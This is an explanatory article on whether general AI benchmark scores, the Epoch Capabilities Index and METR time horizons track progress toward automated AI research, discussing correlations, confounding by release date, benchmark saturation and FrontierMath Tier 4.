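# Measuring progress in automated AI research and its relation to general benchmark results

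## What is being measured, and why general scores may miss it

Research automation is the share of AI research and development work that AI systems carry out. Staff at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use their companies' AI models to help build the next ones. Few people outside the companies can observe this, and most follow AI through general benchmarks, which are fixed tests of broad abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. On many of these tests, the best models now score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them, which researchers call saturation. If general benchmark scores flatten, has progress towards automated AI research flattened too?

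A general benchmark score measures how a model did on a fixed set of questions, while research automation depends on what happens in a company's offices and data centres over weeks and months. Many factors can make the score overstate or understate progress in automation, so it helps to start with the research work itself.

### What AI researchers do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track research automation and divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

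Choosing ideas includes deciding which ones are worth testing. A team might have two proposals for a better training method but only enough computing power to try one. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

In this scheme, designing an experiment covers writing and debugging the code and collecting the data. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) showed eight researchers a typical task of this kind. The task was to replace an existing language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to the others) with a "sparse" version that skips most of the comparisons, then retrain the model a little and measure its performance. One researcher had spent at least a month on variants of this task. Another thought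 automating it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

Once the code works, somebody has to run it. For a large experiment, this means spreading the job over many machines, watching for signs of failure and fixing the run when something breaks. The last step is analysis, where a researcher might compare forty runs to work out whether the new method caused an improvement or a few runs did well by chance.

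The eight researchers Owen interviewed considered some of these stages much slower than others. They described ideas and planning as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as slow. All eight expected engineering tasks to drive automation over the following five years. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the same work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering. Existing tests of research ability also mostly cover engineering, according to Chan and colleagues.

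Four stages describe the work only coarsely. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, breaks it into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the subjective judgement of the people who drew up the list. Even so, readers can use such a list to check which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it leaves out. Epoch AI contrasts retraining a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Progress on the small job is easy to measure, so forecasters tend to extend that trend and hope that progress on the large one follows.

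### Four quantities that people confuse

Test performance is how well a model does on a test. Research automation is the share of research work that AI does in practice. Researcher speed-up is how many times faster people do research with AI than without it. Acceleration is an increase in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, given as a multiple of an earlier rate.

It is easy to confuse automation, engineers' speed and the rate at which models improve. Chan and colleagues cite a company figure from 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure measures automation for one kind of task. It doesn't follow that Google's engineers work twice as fast, much less that Google's models improve twice as fast.

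A hypothetical company shows how much the quantities can diverge. It has ten researchers and enough computing power for ten large experiments a month. Each experiment takes one researcher a full month of 20 working days. Then a new model scores 90% on a coding benchmark where the old one scored 50%, and the researchers hand it most of their coding.

| Stage | Researcher's days per experiment, before | After |
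|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 3 | 3 |
| Writing and debugging code | 10 | 2 |
| Watching the run | 3 | 3 |
| Analysing the results | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Test performance has gone up by 40 points. AI now does work that used to fill 8 of the 20 days, so research automation stands at 40%. The researcher speed-up is 20 divided by 12, or about 1.7. But the company's computers can still run only ten experiments a month, so the researchers finish early and wait for machines. The company learns as much per month as before, and its models improve at the old rate.

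Buying more computers would help, up to a point. Even if the coding took no time, the other 10 days would remain, so the researchers could never become more than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and doesn't change the rest, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Making half the work five times faster gives the 1.7 above.

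The case is a little too strict, since researchers with spare time would presumably think harder about which ten experiments to run and gain something from it. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the next model scores 91% on the same coding benchmark, where little room for improvement is left, but can predict from small trial runs which large experiments will fail. The ten monthly slots then go to better ideas, and the company's models improve faster even though the public score has hardly changed.

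People disagree about how well the case fits real companies. Toner and colleagues describe Amdahl's law as one of several pictures the workshop's participants had in mind. In another, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and faster progress soon clears the remaining bottlenecks. In a third, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

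*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) roughly estimates the gap between researcher speed-up and acceleration. Finding better training methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers who work four times as fast find improvements only twice as fast, because the gain is the square root of the speed-up. Overall capabilities accelerate even less, because better methods are only one source of progress and companies also train with more computing power each year. The square root is a modelling assumption that nobody has measured. Still, it seems safe to conclude that acceleration will be smaller than researcher speed-up as long as research needs anything besides labour.

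### Fixed tests and popular votes

A general benchmark is a list of questions or tasks with a way to mark the answers. For a multiple-choice or mathematics question, a program compares the model's answer with a key. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code and checks the output. The score is usually the percentage that the model got right. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores can be compared.

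Some organisations combine several benchmarks into one index. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses one such index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as it stood in July 2025. The index was a weighted average of seven benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (mathematics), and SciCode and LiveCodeBench (programming). SciCode, whose problems come from scientific research, is the closest to the work described above, but none of the seven requires a model to choose a research question or keep a training run going after a fault.

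The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two models, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards, so a famous name can't sway the vote.

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that is similar to the Elo system in chess. The difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. On the chess scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. These ratings have no upper limit, unlike scores on a fixed test, which stop at 100%. They are also relative, so a model can drop in the ranking when stronger models arrive,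 even if its answers stay the same.

The votes measure preference. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed site of the same type, notes that rankings based on such votes do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability. Voters may like long answers with tidy headings. An earlier attempt to correct Arena's ranking for length and formatting changed the ranking, but could not show whether style was a bias or a real sign of a better answer.

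*RSI Arena* (2026) compared benchmark results with human votes for ten models and found an overall correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation varied widely between benchmarks. WildBench, in which a language model marks chat answers, matched the human ratings most closely, at 0.95, while two sets of competition mathematics problems had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30. With only ten models, any correlation weaker than about 0.65 could easily be chance, so the mathematics results show no detectable link. The length of a model's answers correlated with its human rating at 0.78, about as closely as the benchmarks did overall.

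A fixed test and a vote can rank models differently, and neither measures anything like a month of research. A visitor to Arena judges an answer that takes perhaps a minute to read. If either kind of score stops rising, that is weak evidence about whether a model can run an experiment, and weaker still about whether a company's research is moving faster.

### Who is looking, and what they can see

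The outsiders with a stake in this include evaluators (organisations that test AI models, such as the nonprofit METR), academics, governments, and forecasters who try to predict how fast AI will advance. Their main worry is having too little time to respond. If AI speeds up its own development, Toner and colleagues write, researchers, executives, policymakers and the public will have less time to notice dangerous new capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to intervene. Chan and colleagues add that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not get faster just because AI does. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme speed-up was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and justified preparation.

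Outsiders can find out the most when they have access to a company's internal data. METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. It then spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists what METR saw there: performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees.

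Even in this high-access assessment, METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As part of the same work, METR read a private version of an Anthropic risk report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) evaluates the public version. Readers without access to the redacted evidence and the private report cannot check all of the reasoning.

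Governments have partial access to AI companies' information. In the United States, companies can share information privately with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to talk informally. Toner and colleagues found that the transparency rules then in place in the European Union and California produced little information about research automation in particular.

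Academics and forecasters mostly rely on what companies publish. Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy. They say that companies often have little incentive to collect the data, that the data may be commercially sensitive, and that a company seeking investment may prefer to share numbers that support what it tells investors.

Anyone can also test the models that companies sell. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did this for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tests of abilities that matter for AI research. Such tests do not depend on a company's cooperation, and other people can check the results. But the results lag behind what companies use internally, because researchers at the leading companies often start using a new model before its release. Even a perfect test of every public model would describe tools that the companies'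 own staff may already have replaced.

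## Statistical evidence: do general scores and research scores rise together?

Commercial AI models have thousands of published test scores, and comparing those scores takes almost no effort. If the models that do best on general benchmarks also do best on tests of research work, a general score can serve as at least a rough measure of research ability.

Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Old models were never run on the newest benchmarks, and there is little point in running the newest models on benchmarks where they would get nearly everything right. Comparing models over several years therefore requires a way to link models that have no benchmark in common.

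### One scale for models and tests

Ho and colleagues adapted a method from school examinations, where students who sit different papers still need comparable marks. Epoch AI uses the same approach to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general ability. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A formula turns these numbers into the score to expect:

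expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models all score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%, and the slope determines how quickly the curve climbs in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

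| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point gain in ability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so the same progress looks more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

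An invented example shows how overlapping results place models and tests on one scale. Suppose three tests all have a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the medium one, while a newer model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on the hard one. With this slope, a score of 88% means that the model's ability is 20 points above the test's difficulty, and a score of 50% means that the two are equal. The medium test is therefore level with the older model, and the hard test is level with the newer model, 20 points higher. From this gap, the formula predicts that the older model would score 12% on the hard test, even though it never took that test and the two models share only the medium one.

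A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best fit all the scores. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so only differences on the scale matter. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve provide little information about ability.

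Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports 59 benchmarks and 264 models with an ECI score. The tests range from competition mathematics and chess puzzles to fixing bugs and working out where a photograph was taken. Because harder tests keep being added, the ECI can go on rising after an old test has saturated. But it still reflects what people chose to test, and few of the 59 benchmarks resemble AI research. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. This could happen to a model trained mainly to do AI research.

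The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true, but they chose the assumption for simplicity and then checked how well it worked. It worked quite well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores (an R² of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

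### How closely general benchmarks agree

One number works this well because different tests rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests and ignore the size of the gaps. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

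This gives some reason to think that research ability can be inferred from general scores. If research tests behaved like one more category, their correlation with the other categories would also be around 0.7.

The data behind these figures are thin. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries by chance. Epoch AI also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its account of the analysis.

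Release dates are a bigger problem, as Epoch AI itself points out. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would score the newer of those two higher.

### What release dates do to a correlation

Later AI models are better at nearly everything, so general and research scores can correlate across models released years apart simply because both improve over time. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since older children have bigger feet and know more words. Most of that correlation disappears among children in the same school year.

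Statisticians can estimate how much of a correlation would remain among models of the same age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general scores and research scores correlate at 0.9 with each other, and that each correlates at 0.9 with release date. The correlation with date held fixed, called a partial correlation, is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²) × (1 − *r*₂₃²))

where 1 stands for the general score, 2 for the research score and 3 for the release date. Here that gives (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.47. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so this share falls from 81% to 22%.

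The corrected figure is also very sensitive to the raw correlation. With everything else unchanged, a raw correlation of 0.85 would give a corrected figure of 0.21, while 0.95 would give 0.74. A dozen models are too few to reliably tell 0.85 from 0.95, so a small sample can support almost any conclusion about models of the same age.

Correcting for the date has a drawback too. Later models benefit from newer data, algorithms and training methods, as Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?*, so the correction removes real progress along with the coincidental correlation. The raw correlation is the right figure for checking whether general and research scores both rose over the years. But it isn't enough to conclude from a stall in general scores that research ability has stalled, because the two may have risen during the same period for unrelated reasons.

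### One large dimension and a small one

Researchers use principal component analysis to see how many separate abilities a set of benchmarks measures, which pairwise correlations can't show. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would capture much more of the variation than the others.

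In practice one always does. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the ECI captures about half of the variance. Every benchmark that contributes much to it has a positive weight, and the weights are fairly even, so it looks like a measure of general ability. Other analyses give it an even larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one common factor with 75% of the variance. Zhu's first component had 79.4%, across twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations. (A configuration is a model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear several times.)

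The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applied the methods of human intelligence research to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five benchmarks in the main analysis. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. However, five benchmarks are too few to reveal much beyond a first component, and the models came from a period of very fast improvement.

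Krakauer and Zhu both checked how much of this is due to scores rising over time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variance in these differences, and their average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. So even among models of similar age, those that do well on one general test tend to do well on the rest.

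Model size may explain part of the remaining correlation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor among openly available models appears to be a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Zhu cites figures from Kearns in which adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies mostly keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't repeat the adjustment for those models. A factor that mostly tracked size could still predict research ability if bigger models are also better at research, but it would be less useful for models that companies had improved by other means.

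Epoch AI's second component is much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise, but it matters more for research automation than its size suggests. It gives large positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office tasks or builds factories in a video game, and large negative weights to tests involving video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

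The Claude models in this analysis did better at long, independent computer work than their general ability would suggest. Much of a research engineer's work is of this kind, so two models with the same general score could differ as research engineers. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a geography test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

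Zhu tested whether summarizing benchmark results in a single number loses useful information. The test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one general factor or three factors. The main interest was in four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. These did not form a separate factor, but three factors still predicted their scores better than one, as they did for the other eight benchmarks. The gain was modest and appeared only with the simpler, linear prediction methods, which fitted best. One factor did better with methods based on decision trees. Several skills probably exist beneath the general factor, but current data are too sparse to map them reliably.

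### Predicting time horizon from a general index

The closest thing to a direct test compares the ECI with time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR measures it mostly on software engineering tasks, which are much closer to research work than a science quiz is.

Ho and colleagues randomly split the models for which METR had published a time horizon. They fit a straight line from general ability to the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. Scores on the science test GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average for every model, which is surprising because it consists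 of software tasks. Small samples could easily explain that result, and they are also a reason not to put much weight on the exact ranking of the predictors.

The line predicts the logarithm of the time horizon, so each equal step in ability multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index, so this rule may not hold for later models.

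The current ECI is calculated from 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons and PostTrainBench, a research test in which AI agents train small language models. Its correlation with either one is therefore partly circular. One input hardly affects the ECI of a model with thirty scores, but it could matter a lot for a new model with only four usable scores.

The 2025 result probably doesn't have this problem, because Ho and colleagues compared METR's data with each of their 38 benchmarks in turn, which suggests that time horizon was not one of them. But it does have the release-date problem. The split was random, so many of the models used for the check were probably released between models used for the fit, and their release dates alone might have predicted their time horizons well. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. If ability and time horizon each correlated at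 0.9 with release date, as in the invented example, a correlation of about 0.6 would remain among models of the same age, which would be a real link but one with many exceptions.

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, fits even better. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic published the values only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, reports that values read off that plot predicted the logarithm of time horizon with an R² above 0.99. Both quantities rise from release to release, so the close fit is less remarkable than it sounds. Since most of the benchmarks are internal, outsiders can't easily check whether any of them resemble METR's tasks.

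Predicting the results of new models would be a better test than fitting a line to old ones. The consultant's line gave time horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. But the longest task in METR's set at the time would take a person 30 hours, and very few took more than 16, so METR could not have confirmed the longer figure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes time horizon as highly correlated with the ECI "before it saturated". This left too little data on the most capable models, which matter most for research automation.

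Both measures also seem to have sped up in 2024, which a shared upward trend alone wouldn't explain. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ability of the best models started to grow about 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. METR's researchers had separately noticed that time horizons, which had been doubling every seven months, may have begun to double every four months in 2024, which is 1.75 times as fast. The similar timing and size of these changes suggests that the two measures have something in common besides the passage of time. A likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. However, this is only one event, and the method Ho and colleagues used to detect it is prone to false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time.

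### The missing correlation with research tests

Time horizon still mostly measures software work. Several tests come closer to AI research, including RE-Bench (research engineering problems), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and PaperBench (reproducing published papers). There seems to be no published correlation between MLE-bench or PaperBench and any general index.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts RE-Bench scores in two steps. It first extends the trend in the best models' Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes, and then converts those ratings to RE-Bench scores using an S-shaped curve fitted to results METR provided for eight models. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any steady improvement across eight models, so the forecast relies on a link between chat ratings and research ability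 without really testing it.

The same researchers tested how well general ability predicts a model's score on another benchmark, using 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They fitted each predictor on earlier models and checked it on later ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.068 for a general factor taken from the other benchmarks, 0.080 for the Arena rating, 0.102 for the computing power used in training and 0.146 for release date alone. The error with the general factor was about half the error with release date. Repeating this test with a research benchmark as the target would answer much of the question of whether general and research scores rise together.

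Scores on research tests depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. With a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A general index gives the model a single ability score, so it can't account for this 29-point gap. If different teams test different models with different scaffolds, even a careful study will find a weaker correlation with general scores than really exists.

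### Why the scores move together

Without that evidence, any inference from general scores to research ability depends on why general scores are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them at once. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but companies pay to improve all of them in every release because customers want models that are good at many things. The benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both cases.

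AI systems have varied in how widely their skills apply. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they soon beat specialised systems at many language tasks. More recently, models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that companies are unlikely to have trained on. They also write software in rare programming languages nearly as well as in common ones. Both results suggest that some skill carries over to new tasks.

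However, Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic work and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability were enough. Krakauer adds that companies train on overlapping internet text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks, both of which would make scores rise together even without a single underlying ability. In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed the question as open.

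The two explanations predict different things about research. If the general factor is deep, research ability should rise with it, even in kinds of research that no company has trained its models to do. Two models with the same general ability should be about equally useful to a research team. A saturated test might hide progress, but a harder general test would reveal it, and research ability would have risen by a corresponding amount.

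If the correlation is contingent, research ability will depend on what AI companies choose to train for. They have a reason to train models on their own engineering work, because they are the first to benefit. Research skill could then improve quickly while scores in law or geography stay flat. It could also improve unevenly, with coding far ahead of choosing ideas, because a program can check whether code runs, while judging whether an idea was worth testing takes longer. Either way, the general index would be a poor guide to models' research ability inside the companies.

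The truth may well be in between, with a strong general factor and a few narrower skills, and Krakauer's data fit that picture. After removing the general component, scores in mathematics competitions and graduate-level science were still correlated, as were scores in writing code and step-by-step arithmetic. Between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger, the general component explained 92% of the variance among eight models. From September 2024, after reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%, but that figure comes from only four models and could be due to chance.

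If general benchmarks measure several skills, it helps to know which one research depends on. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the ECI, so a model can score, for example, 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The software index might predict how well a model writes and debugs experiments, but none of them measures how well it chooses which experiment to run.

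Models of the same age and the same ECI would make the best comparison. Matching research scores would support the deep explanation, and large differences would count against it. Epoch AI similarly suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, and AI research is one of the subjects that companies have the most reason to include.

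## How a test can stop moving while research ability grows

General scores can be evidence about research ability only while they still differ between models. Ho and colleagues point out that models now pass very quickly through the middle range of scores, where a test can distinguish between them.

### Why the score stops rising

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows why scores flatten near the top. Take two invented tests with a slope of 0.15, one with a difficulty of 130 and the other with a difficulty of 160:

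| Model's ability | Expected score, difficulty 130 | Expected score, difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 1% |
| 140 | 82% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 18% |
| 160 | 99% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 82% |

A model that improves from 150 to 160 gains 4 percentage points on the easier test and 32 on the harder one. If each test has 100 questions, chance alone typically shifts the gap between two models by about 2.4 points on the easier test and 6.3 on the harder one. The improvement is about five times the noise on the harder test but only one and a half times on the easier one, where it could easily be mistaken for chance.

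Faulty questions can hide even the small gain. Suppose that 4 of the 100 questions on the easier test have a wrong answer in the key because the people who wrote them made a natural mistake. The weaker model, at 150, makes the same mistakes and gets four undeserved points. It also gets about 91 of the other 96 questions right, for a total of 95. The stronger model, at 160, answers the four faulty questions correctly but gets no credit for them. It gets about 95 of the others right, so both models score 95%. The tie depends on the weaker model sharing the question writers' mistakes. If neither model matched the faulty key, they would score about 91% and 95%. The gap would remain, although a model that answered every question correctly would score only 96%.

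A model can't score much above 93% on MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). OpenAI's models went from 43.9% in 2020 (GPT-3) to 86.4% in 2023 (GPT-4), but gained little after that. GPT-4o reached 88.7% the next year, and GPT-4.1 got to 90.2% the year after. Anyone who followed only MMLU would have concluded that progress nearly stopped in 2024, although it appears to have sped up that year on Ho and colleagues' combined scale.

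### Short questions, leaks and voters

Scores on a test can also stop rising because its questions are too short. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI describes the usual reasoning test as a set of text-only problems that are easy to mark and that a human expert can solve within several hours. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete.

If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, their scores on one-step questions will look like a tie. But in a job of 100 steps where any mistake ruins the result, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. In real jobs a mistake doesn't always ruin the result, because models catch some of their own. Still, a research engineer's work contains many long chains of steps, and a test made of short questions would miss most of the difference between these two models.

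A test can also stop moving if its answers end up in the training data. A model can then reach the maximum score from memory, leaving a later model that reasons much better no room to show it. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the company noze, reports a possible example. Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but only 39% on a test rebuilt without historical software flaws. The two scores alone don't show whether Astra remembered the old flaws or the new ones are harder.

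Rankings based on votes, such as Arena's, have no maximum score, but scores can still flatten if voters mostly ask for things that every strong model does well. Suppose one request in ten is hard, and a new model is much better than an old one at hard requests but no better at everyday ones, such as rewriting an email. If the new model wins 90% of the votes on hard requests and 50% on the rest, it wins 54% overall, which is a lead of about 28 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If every request were hard, the lead would be about 380 points.

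RSI Arena's small comparison found no link between competition mathematics and votes, which is slight evidence that votes miss this kind of progress. But real differences in helpfulness could also be shrinking. Shrinking gaps at the top of a vote-based ranking are therefore weak evidence of a plateau in research ability. Counting the votes on hard requests separately would help. The ECI doesn't resolve this, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style rankings.

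### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to ceiling

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems and went from launch to saturation in fourteen months.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48 unpublished problems (13%) in each of two runs. Together the runs solved eight different problems, so a model's score on one run depended somewhat on luck. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

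OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, so it was natural to suspect a leak. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had held back. A leak should produce the opposite pattern, so this is fairly good evidence against one, even with so few problems.

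Errors in the problems mattered more. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had denied several models credit for a problem they had solved, and that another problem was faulty, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The figure had grown to 42% by the time Epoch AI released the revised version in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems as corrected and 7 as removed.

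If models had been unable to get credit for any of the 19, none could have scored above 62% on the old version, but the real effect was smaller. The company Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained about ten points and led Tier 4 with 88%. So most of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% came from better models, and a smaller part from the corrections.

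In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 problems that remain unpublished. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the model "saturates" Tier 4. In the results from OpenAI that Vellum reproduces, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% (36 problems) and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% (30 problems), so the test still separated the three models. But it can't measure much improvement beyond Astra. With the slope of 0.15 from the invented tests, 39 correct answers would put a model 20 points above the test's difficulty, and 40 would put it 25 points above. A perfect score would put no upper limit on the estimate of a model's ability.

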